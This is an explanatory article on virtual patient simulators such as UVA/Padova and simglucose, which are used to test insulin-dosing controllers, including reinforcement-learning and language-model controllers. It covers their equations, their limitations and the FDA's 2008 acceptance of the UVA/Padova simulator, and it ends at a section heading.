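# Virtual patient simulators for testing insulin-dosing algorithms and AI controllers

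## What is a virtual patient, and why test insulin dosing on one?

In diabetes research, a virtual patient is one set of parameter values for a mathematical model of glucose and insulin. Different values represent different people, such as someone heavier or someone whose glucose drops further on the same dose. A simulator combines the model with a collection of virtual patients and with smaller models of the sensor, the pump and the meals. Engineers test insulin-dosing software on a simulator before any real person depends on it. The University of Virginia and the University of Padova developed the best-known one, the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials.

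### Why insulin is hard to dose

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease in which the body destroys the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas. Insulin lets the body's tissues take glucose out of the blood and store it. Without insulin, glucose builds up in the blood, so a person with type 1 diabetes takes insulin for life, by injection or through a pump that infuses it under the skin. Basal insulin is a steady background supply that covers the glucose the liver releases between meals and overnight. A bolus is a single dose for a meal or a high glucose reading.

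Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly because its molecules cluster in groups of two and six, which must break apart before the insulin can pass into the blood. Manufacturers changed a few amino acids so that this happens sooner, according to the review *Impact of structure and formulation changes on the function of insulin products*. The resulting "rapid-acting" insulins are faster, but still take 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. A table in *Therapeutics of Diabetes Mellitus* gives total durations of 3 to 5 hours for insulin aspart and up to 6.5 hours for insulin lispro.

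So at most moments of the day some earlier dose is still working. Insulin on board is the insulin already delivered that has not yet finished acting, and anyone who works out a new dose has to subtract it. Two personal numbers supply the rest of the sum. The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor (CF), which some sources call insulin sensitivity, is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. Take a person with a CR of 10 g and a CF of 50 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Glucose stands at 200 mg/dL, the target is 100, and one unit is still on board:

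dose = 60/10 + (200 − 100)/50 − 1 = 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units

If the insulin on board is left out, the answer is 8 units. The extra unit will take glucose about 50 mg/dL lower than planned, to around 50 mg/dL, hours after the meal and perhaps while the person is asleep. Clinicians call this mistake insulin stacking. The formula also makes dosing look more exact than it is, because CR and CF are estimates, and exercise, illness and ordinary day-to-day variation shift them.

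### Too much, too little, and how to score the difference

Too much insulin causes harm within hours through hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets thresholds at 70 and 54 mg/dL. A reading below 70 mg/dL is clinically important whether or not the person has symptoms. Below 54 mg/dL, the brain starts to run short of fuel and the person needs to act immediately. A severe episode, which the association defines as one requiring someone else's help, can progress to seizure, coma or death.

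Too little insulin mostly does harm over years, as high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial found that rates of these complications in people with type 1 diabetes were 50 to 76% lower with intensive treatment than with standard treatment. But when the body has almost no insulin, as when a pump stops delivering, the blood can turn acidic over hours to days. This condition, called ketoacidosis, can be fatal.

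Reducing the risk of high blood glucose can increase the risk of low blood glucose. Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues (2000) noted in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data* that intensive treatment came with at least a threefold rise in severe hypoglycaemia, and they described the patient's task as a lifelong optimisation problem.

The most common measure of glucose control is time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For many adults, the American Diabetes Association recommends more than 70% of the day in range (nearly 17 hours), less than 4% below 70 mg/dL (under an hour) and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL (under 15 minutes). Some researchers use narrower bands. The 2025 *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* covers "time in tight range", 70 to 140 mg/dL, and *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores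 AI controllers on roughly 72 to 144 mg/dL. Percentages based on different bands can't be compared directly.

Time in range has a cruder fault as well. It treats 69 and 40 mg/dL alike, since both are simply out of range. Kovatchev and colleagues built a risk index that tells them apart. For a glucose value G in mg/dL,

f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

r(G) = 10 × f(G)²

The constants come from symmetry. Glucose meters read from about 20 to 600 mg/dL, and the target range is near the low end. The researchers wanted a stretched scale on which 20 and 600 are equally far from zero on opposite sides, as are 70 and 180. Those two conditions fix 1.084 and 5.381, and the factor 1.509 makes r run from 0 to 100.

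At 50 mg/dL, ln G is 3.912, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.994, multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.50, and ten times the square is 22.5. The same steps for other values give:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | f(G) | Risk r(G) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.50 | 22.5 |
| 70 | −0.88 | 7.8 |
| 112 | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 1.50 | 22.4 |

Risk is lowest near 112 mg/dL. The score rises to 22.5 at 50 mg/dL but only to 7.7 at 180, and glucose has to reach about 250 before the score matches the one at 50. The Low Blood Glucose Index is the average risk score of readings below that lowest-risk level, with every other reading counted as 0. The High Blood Glucose Index does the same for readings above it.

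Kovatchev and colleagues tested the two indices on 96 adults who measured their own glucose for a month, 43 of whom had suffered repeated severe lows in the previous year. The low index was 5.2 in those 43 and 2.0 in the rest, while average glucose did not distinguish the two groups. Together with the person's history and the speed of the risk changes, the low index accounted for 46% of the variance in severe episodes over the next six months. This is decent support for the low side of the scale. But the way the scale weighs lows against highs, with a reading of 70 scoring the same as one of 180, is the researchers' assumption and is not based on counts of injuries.

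### The closed loop and its controllers

In automated insulin delivery, also called the artificial pancreas, software does much of this work. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a small electrode under the skin, reports glucose every few minutes. A controller (any algorithm that sets insulin doses) uses the readings and the record of past insulin to calculate the next dose. The pump delivers it, and the next readings show how the body responded.

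This loop has two delays. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood, and the insulin then takes an hour or two to peak. The readings are also noisy. *The 'Designer' Artificial Pancreas* (Daly, 2025) gives an average error of just under 9% for the newest sensors, enough to turn a true 75 mg/dL into a reading of 69. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues write that the two delays together help explain why most current systems remain "hybrid". The software in these systems adjusts insulin around the clock, commonly every five minutes, but with few exceptions the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

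Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method from industrial engineering, sets the insulin dose by adding three terms, based on the current gap between measured glucose and the target, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast glucose is changing. Engineers can understand and tune it easily, but it reacts only once glucose has moved, which is late after a meal. The accumulated term can also keep adding insulin before an earlier dose has taken effect.

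A model predictive control (MPC) controller uses a small model of the patient to forecast glucose under different possible doses. It picks the plan with the best forecast, delivers the first step and repeats the process at the next reading. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomised crossover trial in people in which a personalised MPC controller achieved 74.4% time in range, against 63.7% for PID, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the model, so an MPC controller will look better than it should on a simulator that shares its equations. Some commercial systems instead use fuzzy logic, a set of graded rules that imitate a clinician's decisions.

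Reinforcement learning (RL) starts without a dosing rule. The program tries doses, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose a dose from its observations, to earn more reward. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) sets the reward at each step to 10 × (100 − r), where r is the risk index above, with a penalty of 15,000 if glucose falls to 39 mg/dL or lower. The program gives many overdoses while learning, so it is trained on virtual patients. This also fits the policy to those patients. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports that policies trained with eight RL methods that include explicit safety limits frequently broke those limits on virtual patients outside the training group.

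The newest controllers use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Sarkar trained two fairly small models to copy the doses of a reinforcement-learning controller and explain each one, with a separate layer of fixed rules that can reduce or block a dose. On ten virtual adults, the better model reached 73.5% time in range, against 69.8% for a conventional basal-bolus calculation, even though only the conventional method knew about the meals. But the model's failure rate, for glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, was 1.6%, against 0.35% for the conventional method, and on ten virtual adolescents its time in range was also worse. Li and colleagues' agent has more freedom. It reads the sensor and the pump's records, keeps notes on how the patient has responded before, chooses an action and decides when to check again. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model and one decision an hour, it scored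 73.5 out of 100 on a composite of time in range, lows and variability, while OpenAPS, an open-source dosing program, scored 71.2.

### What a simulated trial offers

Both results come from simulated trials, which all follow much the same procedure. The researcher picks a virtual patient and schedules meals and other events. The sensor model produces a reading, the controller calculates a dose, the pump model delivers it, and the simulator's equations update the patient's glucose and insulin up to the next reading. In Li and colleagues' main tests, this cycle repeats for 72 simulated hours.

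The controller receives only the imperfect sensor signal, but the program also records the true glucose and calculates the score from it, using 864 values, one every five minutes, for each 72-hour run. No such record exists for a real patient. The researcher can also save the patient, the calendar and the seed that generates the random noise, then replay the same three days with a different controller, so any change in the score comes from the dosing. A clinical trial has to average over many people and weeks to get near that, because a real patient's days can't be repeated exactly.

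A person who takes 7 units of insulin at dinner will never learn what 6 or 8 would have done, but a researcher using a simulator can replay the same meal with 6 units, 8 units and the doses in between, then compare the glucose curves.

Because nobody gets hurt, researchers can test insulin dosing on virtual patients in situations that no ethics committee would let them create on purpose in people. The 212 tasks of Li and colleagues include a patient who takes a bolus for a meal, cancels the meal and then does physical activity, and a pump that silently delivers too little insulin while the sensor reads falsely high.

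The value of these tests depends on whether the model behaves like a person. A simulator includes only the effects its builders modelled. Many describe a meal by its carbohydrate, for instance, while Al-Dhaleai and colleagues point out that fat and protein can delay and prolong the rise in glucose. A controller that handles simulated meals well may therefore never have been tested on a delayed, prolonged rise. If all the virtual patients share this omission, only a comparison with measurements from real people can reveal it, however many virtual patients are tested.

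## How does the UVA/Padova model turn a meal and a dose into a glucose curve?

The UVA/Padova model is a set of differential equations. Each one gives the rate at which one quantity changes, such as the glucose in the stomach or the insulin under the skin. The computer starts from known amounts, calculates every rate, uses the rates to update the amounts a short time later, and repeats. The glucose curve shows one of those quantities over time.

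### From two equations to a full simulator

In 1979 Richard Bergman, Claudio Cobelli and two colleagues published the minimal model, a way to estimate a person's insulin sensitivity from a glucose test. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, write it as

dG/dt = −(SG + X) × G + SG × Gb + GIR/VG

dX/dt = −p2 × X + p2 × SI × (I − Ib)

G and I are the concentrations of glucose and insulin in the blood, and Gb and Ib are their resting, or basal, values. GIR is the rate at which a clinician infuses glucose into a vein, and VG is the volume through which that glucose spreads. SG measures how strongly glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin. X is the action of insulin, which follows the insulin level after a delay of about 1/p2 minutes, and SI sets the strength of that action.

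The minimal model is enough for estimating SI but far too simple for testing a controller, because it doesn't represent the stomach or insulin under the skin. Its variable X also combines the two ways insulin lowers glucose, which are reducing the liver's release of glucose and increasing the tissues' uptake of it. Pompa, Panunzi and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system*, call models of this size "compact" and those meant to represent the whole system "maximal". An early maximal model, by Sorensen, tracks glucose and insulin separately in the brain, heart and lungs, liver, gut, kidneys and outer tissues.

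Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, finds two faults in the older large models. They describe an average person, so testing a controller on them doesn't show how it handles unusual patients. Their builders also fitted them only to glucose and insulin levels in the blood. A model that has glucose entering from the gut too fast can still fit those levels if tissue uptake is also too fast.

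The University of Padova group had richer data from an earlier study, in which 204 people without diabetes ate a meal containing one labelled form of glucose while researchers infused two others into a vein. The labels let the researchers estimate how much glucose came from the meal, how much came from the liver and how much the tissues took up. The group then fitted each part of the model separately, using the measured curves as that part's inputs. This produced a model of healthy people. To model type 1 diabetes, the group replaced the model's insulin-producing cells with insulin from a pump.

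### Glucose in the blood

The simulator has three main versions, S2008, S2013 and S2017, named by year. The equations below come from S2008, and S2013 kept most of them.

The average adult in S2013 weighs 70 kg and has a resting glucose of 120 mg/dL and a carbohydrate ratio of 15.9 g per unit. For a meal with 50 g of carbohydrate, this person's bolus is 50/15.9, or 3.1 units.

The model divides glucose between two connected compartments. Gp is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly. Gt is the glucose in slower tissues, mainly muscle and fat. Both are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

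dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1 × Gp + k2 × Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k1 × Gp − k2 × Gt

G = Gp/VG

EGP, endogenous glucose production, is the glucose that the liver and kidneys release. Ra is the rate at which glucose from the meal appears in the blood. Uii is insulin-independent uptake by the brain and red blood cells, which is constant in the model. E is the glucose lost in the urine. Uid is insulin-dependent uptake, which happens only in the slow compartment. The constants k1 and k2 set how fast glucose moves between the two compartments. Dividing Gp by the volume VG gives G, the concentration that a blood test measures.

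Before the meal, these flows cancel. The patient's basal insulin rate keeps glucose steady during fasting, so the curve is flat at 120 mg/dL.

A meal contains much more glucose than the blood holds. Fifty grams in a 70 kg person is 714 mg/kg. If 90% of it reached the blood and VG were about 2 dL/kg (round figures for illustration), the concentration would rise by about 320 mg/dL with no glucose removal. In a simulated meal with a well-chosen bolus, it rises by 40 to 80 mg/dL.

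### The bolus

The pump model delivers insulin as a stepwise basal rate plus boluses. Together they form the infusion rate IIR, which flows into a depot under the skin:

dIsc1/dt = −(kd + ka1) × Isc1 + IIR

dIsc2/dt = kd × Isc1 − ka2 × Isc2

RaI = ka1 × Isc1 + ka2 × Isc2

Isc1 is insulin still in clusters, which break up at rate kd into single molecules, Isc2. Clusters enter the blood at rate ka1 and single molecules at rate ka2. RaI is the total rate at which insulin enters the blood.

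Pompa and colleagues point out that if ka1 is zero and ka2 equals kd, these equations reduce to a simpler pair that Roman Hovorka's group at Cambridge uses. The simpler pair has a single time constant and is easy to solve by hand. If that constant is 55 minutes, the value Pompa and colleagues adopt for one of their models, absorption is fastest 55 minutes after the bolus. By then 26% of the dose has left the skin, compared with 64% after two hours and 93% after four. For the 3.1-unit bolus, that is 0.8 units at 55 minutes and about 2 units at two hours.

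Once in the body, insulin moves back and forth between the blood (Ip) and the liver (Il), and both places break it down:

dIp/dt = −(m2 + m4) × Ip + m1 × Il + RaI

dIl/dt = −(m1 + m3) × Il + m2 × Ip

The rates m1 and m2 control the exchange, m3 controls breakdown in the liver, and m4 controls breakdown elsewhere. The developers assume that the liver accounts for 60% of the clearance at steady state. Dividing Ip by a volume gives the insulin concentration I, which is used in the equations for the liver and the tissues.

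### The meal

The whole meal, D milligrams of glucose, enters the stomach at once. The stomach has a solid compartment and a liquid one, and a third compartment stands for the gut:

dQsto1/dt = −kgri × Qsto1 + D × δ(t)

dQsto2/dt = −kempt × Qsto2 + kgri × Qsto1

dQgut/dt = −kabs × Qgut + kempt × Qsto2

Ra = f × kabs × Qgut/BW

The symbol δ(t) marks the instant of eating. Grinding turns solid food into liquid at rate kgri, the liquid empties into the gut at rate kempt, and the gut absorbs it at rate kabs. A fraction f of the absorbed glucose reaches the blood, and dividing by body weight BW puts Ra in the same units as the other flows.

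All of these rates are constant except kempt, which depends on how much food is in the stomach. Writing Qsto for the solid and liquid together:

kempt = kmin + (kmax − kmin)/2 × {tanh[α(Qsto − b × D)] − tanh[β(Qsto − c × D)] + 2}

The function tanh switches smoothly from −1 to +1, and α and β set how sharp the switches are. The constants b and c are fractions of the meal, with b the larger. When the stomach is full, Qsto is above both b × D and c × D, so both tanh terms are +1 and cancel. The bracket then equals 2, and the stomach empties at its fastest rate, kmax. Between the two thresholds, the first term is −1 and the second is still +1, so the bracket is 0 and emptying slows to kmin. When the stomach is nearly empty, both terms are −1 and cancel again, so the rate returns to kmax.

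If b were 0.8 and c were 0.1, the 50 g meal would leave the stomach quickly until about 40 g remained, slowly until about 5 g remained, and then quickly again. This gives a surge of glucose soon after eating and then a long, steady supply. The surge arrives while most of the bolus is still under the skin, so the curve rises before it falls.

### Liver, tissues and kidneys

As insulin rises, the liver cuts its output:

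EGP = kp1 − kp2 × Gp − kp3 × XL

Here kp1 is the liver's glucose output when no glucose or insulin is present, kp2 is the effect of glucose on that output, and kp3 is the liver's sensitivity to insulin. XL is the delayed insulin signal that acts on the liver. The model delays the signal by passing it through two compartments in a row, each with the rate ki. The liver therefore keeps releasing glucose for a while after glucose from the meal starts to arrive.

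Muscle and fat take up glucose at the rate

Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx × X) × Gt/(Km0 + Gt)

dX/dt = −p2U × X + p2U × (I − Ib)

This is the Michaelis-Menten form, used for enzymes and transporters that can saturate. The fraction Gt/(Km0 + Gt) is one half when Gt equals Km0, and doubling Gt from there raises it only to two thirds, so uptake grows by a third. Extra glucose alone therefore can't bring a high reading down quickly. Insulin raises the maximum uptake rate through X, and Vmx sets how much a given amount of insulin raises it. X is measured from the basal level, so it is zero before the bolus and would fall below zero if the pump stopped.

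The kidneys act only at high concentrations:

E = ke1 × (Gp − ke2) when Gp is above ke2, and 0 otherwise

In people, glucose usually starts to appear in the urine when blood glucose reaches around 180 mg/dL, so the model's term for urinary glucose loss has little effect after a 50 g meal that is well covered by insulin. It matters when a pump fails, because urine loss then limits how high blood glucose can climb.

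Glucose from the meal reaches the blood first, and its concentration rises. Over the next hour or two, insulin reduces the liver's glucose output and increases uptake by the tissues, the slow phase of stomach emptying reduces the supply from the meal, and the concentration starts to fall. For the average adult, it peaks between 160 and 200 mg/dL and is between 102 and 132 mg/dL three hours after the meal. This shape is not evidence for the model, because the S2013 developers chose each virtual patient's carbohydrate ratio so that a 50 g meal would produce it.

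### What the controller receives

The sensor's lag behind the blood has its own equation. Gs is the glucose in the fluid under the skin, and the time constant Ts sets how slowly it follows G:

dGs/dt = (G − Gs)/Ts

If blood glucose falls steadily at 2 mg/dL per minute and Ts is 10 minutes, the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high. After the peak of the 50 g meal, a controller would therefore overestimate how much glucose was left to correct.

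Besides the delay, the sensor model in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) includes a random calibration error and noise. The noise is correlated from one reading to the next, so averaging several readings does not remove it. Kovatchev and colleagues tuned the model to three devices then on the market, the Freestyle Navigator, the Guardian RT and a seven-day Dexcom, and expected its errors to be larger than those of real sensors in a supervised trial. The pump model covers two pumps, the OmniPod and the Deltec Cozmo.

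### Drawing a virtual patient

Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues gave three virtual patients the same 75 g of carbohydrate and 5 units of insulin. The glucose and insulin curves differed from patient to patient. S2008 has 26 free parameters, and the most important are the liver's sensitivity to insulin (kp3) and the tissues' (Vmx), according to Visentin.

To create a virtual patient, the simulator draws all the parameters together from a joint distribution, defined by a list of averages and a covariance matrix that describes how much each parameter varies and which ones tend to vary together. Without the covariances, it could combine stomach parameters from one kind of person with liver parameters from another and produce a patient who could not exist.

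The averages and the covariance matrix came from the fits to the 204 people without diabetes, because nobody had comparable tracer data from a large group with type 1 diabetes. The developers kept the matrix unchanged and shifted some of the averages. They assumed higher resting glucose output in type 1 diabetes, higher insulin sensitivity in children and lower insulin sensitivity in adolescents. They took the parameters for insulin absorption under the skin from the literature and treated them as unrelated to the others. This produced 100 virtual adults, 100 virtual adolescents and 100 virtual children.

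This procedure assumes that people with type 1 diabetes have a different average from people without it but vary around that average in the same way. Years of high glucose, or of injecting insulin, might well change the pattern of variation too. The 204 people also ate only one meal each, so their data don't show how one person varies from breakfast to dinner.

Random draws can also produce bodies that make no physiological sense. For S2013 Dalla Man and colleagues therefore kept a virtual patient only if it passed three tests:

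- The carbohydrate ratio is at most 30 g per unit for adults and adolescents, or 40 for children.
- Without any insulin, glucose settles above 300 mg/dL.
- The Mahalanobis distance from the average patient is below the 95th percentile.

The 300 mg/dL test excludes anyone who could manage without injected insulin, since such a person would not have type 1 diabetes. The limits on the carbohydrate ratio remove people who need almost no insulin for a meal, though the published table of the final population includes an adolescent with a ratio of 32.2 g per unit, slightly over the stated limit.

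Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of parameters is, given which parameters normally go together. For a parameter list x, with averages μ and covariance matrix Σ,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two normally distributed parameters have a correlation of 0.8. The cut-off for d² with two such parameters is about 6. A candidate two standard deviations above average on both has a d² of 4.4, so the computer keeps it. A candidate two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other has a d² of 40, so the computer rejects it, even though each value is just as close to average as in the first candidate.

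The cut-off removes unusual draws from the virtual population, but real clinics see unusual patients. Testing on this population is therefore less likely to reveal failures that occur only with rare physiology.

The two populations differ a good deal on average:

| Group | Weight, kg (S2008 / S2013) | Carbohydrate ratio, g per unit (S2008 / S2013) | Fasting glucose, mg/dL (S2008 / S2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
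| Adults | 79.7 / 69.7 | 10.5 / 15.9 | 143 / 120 |
| Adolescents | 54.7 / 48.8 | 9.3 / 16.0 | 144 / 118 |
| Children | 39.8 / 30.0 | 14.0 / 23.6 | 143 / 120 |

For a 50 g meal, the average virtual adult takes 4.8 units of insulin in S2008 and 3.1 in S2013. Part of the difference comes from a new way of deriving the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio. Even so, a fixed dosing rule moved from S2008 to S2013 will give about 50% more insulin than the patient's own ratio calls for, and one moved the other way will give about a third too little.

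### What S2013 added

The 2013 update dealt mainly with low glucose. Experiments in people with type 1 diabetes had shown that insulin works harder as glucose falls, which is dangerous, because a low then deepens itself. Dalla Man and colleagues put this into the uptake equation:

Uid = [Vm0 + Vmx × X × (1 + r1 × risk)] × Gt/(Km0 + Gt)

The risk term adapts the blood glucose risk function that Kovatchev and colleagues built for scoring. It is 0 when glucose is at or above the patient's resting level, Gb. Below that, it equals 10 × f(G)², where f(G) = log[(G/Gb)^r2], and it stops growing once glucose falls to 60 mg/dL. The parameters r1 and r2 differ between patients. For someone with a resting level of 120 mg/dL, the risk term is 5.8 times as large at 60 mg/dL as at 90.

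The extra action begins as soon as glucose drops below Gb, so the choice of Gb now matters. S2008 drew it from a distribution averaging 140 mg/dL. Dalla Man and colleagues lowered the average to 120 mg/dL, which was about the target in their closed-loop trials.

The team tested the new risk term on data from 32 people with type 1 diabetes whose glucose clinicians had lowered to 50 mg/dL under controlled conditions. They had no tracer data, so they added the term to the minimal model, fitted that model to the readings above 60 mg/dL and used it to forecast the rest. The forecast was too low, as they had expected. They attributed the gap to counterregulation, the body's defence against low glucose, which the minimal model leaves out. That explanation is reasonable, but an overstated risk term would also make the forecast too low, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

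S2013 has its own model of that defence. Glucagon is a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, and many people with type 1 diabetes still produce some. In the model the pancreas secretes it when glucose is below its resting level, and also in proportion to how fast glucose is falling. The developers divide the response to low glucose by the insulin level plus one, so glucagon is weakest after an overdose, when the patient needs it most. The liver equation gains a term for it:

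EGP = kp1 − kp2 × Gp − kp3 × XL + ξ × XH

XH is the delayed effect of glucagon above its basal level, and ξ is the liver's response to it. The glucagon defence fades over years of diabetes, so the developers also gave each virtual patient a duration of illness, drawn from published statistics on age at diagnosis. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how fast the defence fades. Two more equations model glucagon injected under the skin, for controllers that use both insulin and glucagon.

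### What S2017 added

In S2008 and S2013, the parameters do not vary with time of day, so a virtual patient starting from the same state responds identically to the same meal at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Dalla Man and colleagues warned that this would make simulations with several meals unrealistic.

The simulator's daily variation in insulin sensitivity is based on data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes who ate identical 50 g meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Their insulin sensitivity was lower at breakfast on average, but people varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted them into seven daily patterns, estimated how common each one was, and assigned every virtual patient to a pattern. With about three people per pattern, the probabilities are rough. The variation itself is real, though, and a simulator with an uncertain daily rhythm is a harder test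 for a controller than one with none.

Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, built these patterns into S2017, so each patient's basal rate and carbohydrate ratio now change over the day. They also added the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose. They replaced the model of insulin absorption with one for current fast-acting products, added inhaled insulin and insulin delivered into the skin, and wrote new error models for continuous sensors and fingerstick meters. Developers have since added long-acting injected insulins, first glargine and then degludec in *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison*, so researchers can simulate people who don't use a pump.

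### Other simulators

The published feature lists of all three versions leave out exercise, which often causes low blood glucose. Other models include it. Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019), at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), added exercise to Hovorka's Cambridge equations in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. Deichmann, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, used a version of the minimal model with two glucose compartments and put most of the detail into exercise.

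| Model | How insulin lowers glucose | Exercise | Virtual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (Hovorka) | Separate effects on the movement of glucose into tissue, its use there, and liver output | None in the core equations | 18, from data on people with type 1 diabetes, with some parameters from the literature |
| OHSU (Resalat and colleagues) | The same separate effects | Strengthens all of them during the workout | Any number, by drawing new insulin sensitivities and weights |
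| Deichmann and colleagues | One combined effect | Changes glucose uptake, liver output and insulin sensitivity, some of it for up to two days | One average patient, which researchers adjust to individuals |

The OHSU and Deichmann models differ in how long exercise raises insulin sensitivity. In the OHSU model, running at 60% of maximal oxygen use with half the muscle mass active multiplies insulin's effect on tissue glucose uptake by almost five, but the extra effect is gone within a couple of hours of stopping. In the Deichmann model, the increase in insulin sensitivity decays with a time constant of 600 minutes, so more than a third of it remains ten hours later. Low blood glucose during the night after afternoon exercise is a known danger, and tests that use only the OHSU patients would rarely include it.

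Deichmann and colleagues also model how long exercise depletes the liver's glucose store, which makes glucose drop faster, and how very intense exercise can raise glucose. They had no independent data to check the effect of intense exercise. They estimated the depletion from healthy people only, so that estimate relies on the same kind of assumption as the UVA/Padova covariance matrix.

The groups also generate their virtual patients differently. Resalat and colleagues cut the published insulin sensitivities by 60%, because those values described people without diabetes, and then drew new patients from normal distributions. They set the correlations between the sensitivity factors by hand, at 75% for one pair and 25% for another. The UVA/Padova correlations come from measurements, though in people without diabetes. Resalat and colleagues screened their patients in a similar way to S2013,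 requiring that glucose exceed 300 mg/dL without insulin and that a large dose bring it down. Of 100 draws, 99 passed.

### simglucose and the official software

The official program runs inside MATLAB's Simulink, a commercial engineering package. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* reports that version 3.2 uses the S2013 equations without any daily rhythm, and counts 33 virtual patients. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* gives the default population as 30. By either count, ordinary users get about a tenth of the 300 patients the developers describe.

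Most AI researchers want to work in Python, but *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the official version restricts them to algorithms that fit inside a Simulink block. Many instead use simglucose, an open-source Python program. *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose* (Xie, 2018) describes it as a reimplementation of the 2008 version for research only. Simglucose has 10 virtual adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children, sensor and pump models, a random meal generator, and the standard interface for reinforcement learning.

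By that description, simglucose has none of the S2013 and S2017 additions. SmartCGMS, a separate simulation package, reproduces simglucose by running the S2013 equations with ξ set to zero. That switches off glucagon but keeps the stronger insulin action during lows, so the two accounts don't match exactly. In both, glucagon doesn't raise the patient's glucose during a low. Leaving out glucagon makes simulated lows worse than real ones, while leaving out the stronger insulin action makes them milder, and the equations alone aren't enough to determine which error is larger for a given patient. The simglucose patients also have no daily rhythm, so their physiology is the same every morning, even when a policy trains on them for a simulated month.

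A reimplementation can introduce errors. In 2022 a user named Manuel reported in *Units in the Meal Absoption Model* that the code for stomach emptying added a quantity in milligrams to one in grams. For a 50 g meal on an empty stomach, the program used a meal size D of 50 instead of 50,000. Both thresholds in the emptying formula then fall below 50 mg, so the stomach's contents stay above them until it is practically empty, and the slow phase of the meal vanishes. Manuel plotted the appearance of glucose against the curve in the 2007 paper on the healthy model. The original code gave the wrong shape, and the correct units gave a much closer one. Xie agreed and promised a fix.

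Xie also warns of small differences between the packaged release of simglucose and the current code. Meals may therefore reach the blood at different speeds in two studies that both name simglucose, and a controller that looks quick enough in one may look slow in the other. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, uses simglucose for a different kind of test. An AI agent that cannot see the simulator gets two initial experiments, chooses four more, and has to work out equations that predict how glucose will respond to new inputs.

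## What exactly did the FDA accept in 2008?

In January 2008, the FDA agreed that researchers could use results from the UVA/Padova simulator in place of animal tests when applying to test an insulin controller on people. The agency did not approve the simulator as a product or agree that a controller that does well on virtual patients is safe for real ones.

### From animal tests to a master file

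In 2006 the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation (JDRF), a charity, began funding a group of universities to develop an artificial pancreas. Regulators at the time wanted evidence from animals, such as dogs or pigs, before any test in people. *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system from the device company Medtronic that researchers tried on 8 dogs and later on 10 people. The Virginia and Padova groups found animal studies slow and argued that a large simulation would show more about the differences between people than a small animal trial could.

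The simulator's developers submitted it to the FDA and asked to use it instead of animals in their own closed-loop experiments. Cobelli (2022), one of the developers, says in the talk *The FDA Accepted UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the FDA accepted it on 18 January 2008 (master file 1521).

A master file is a package of technical information that its owner deposits with the FDA. Other applicants can refer to it with the owner's permission, so reviewers can check the details without the owner having to publish them. The FDA does not approve master files, but its reviewers consult one when an application relies on it.

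The first such application came almost at once. On 17 April 2008 the FDA granted the University of Virginia an investigational device exemption (IDE), which lets researchers use a device in a human study before the agency has authorised its sale. Kovatchev and colleagues write that the evidence for the controller's safety and effectiveness came entirely from simulation. Cobelli lists a second approval, for the Padova trial, dated 20 May and marked "EC". This almost certainly means that it came from an ethics committee rather than the FDA, since Cobelli also complains that Italy has no equivalent of the IDE.

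The human studies began that summer. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of Type 1 Diabetes* (2011), a press release evidently written in 2008, reports that five patients in Virginia and three in Padova had used the system. It also claims that skipping animal trials cut development time from several years to six months.

### How researchers used the simulator in an application

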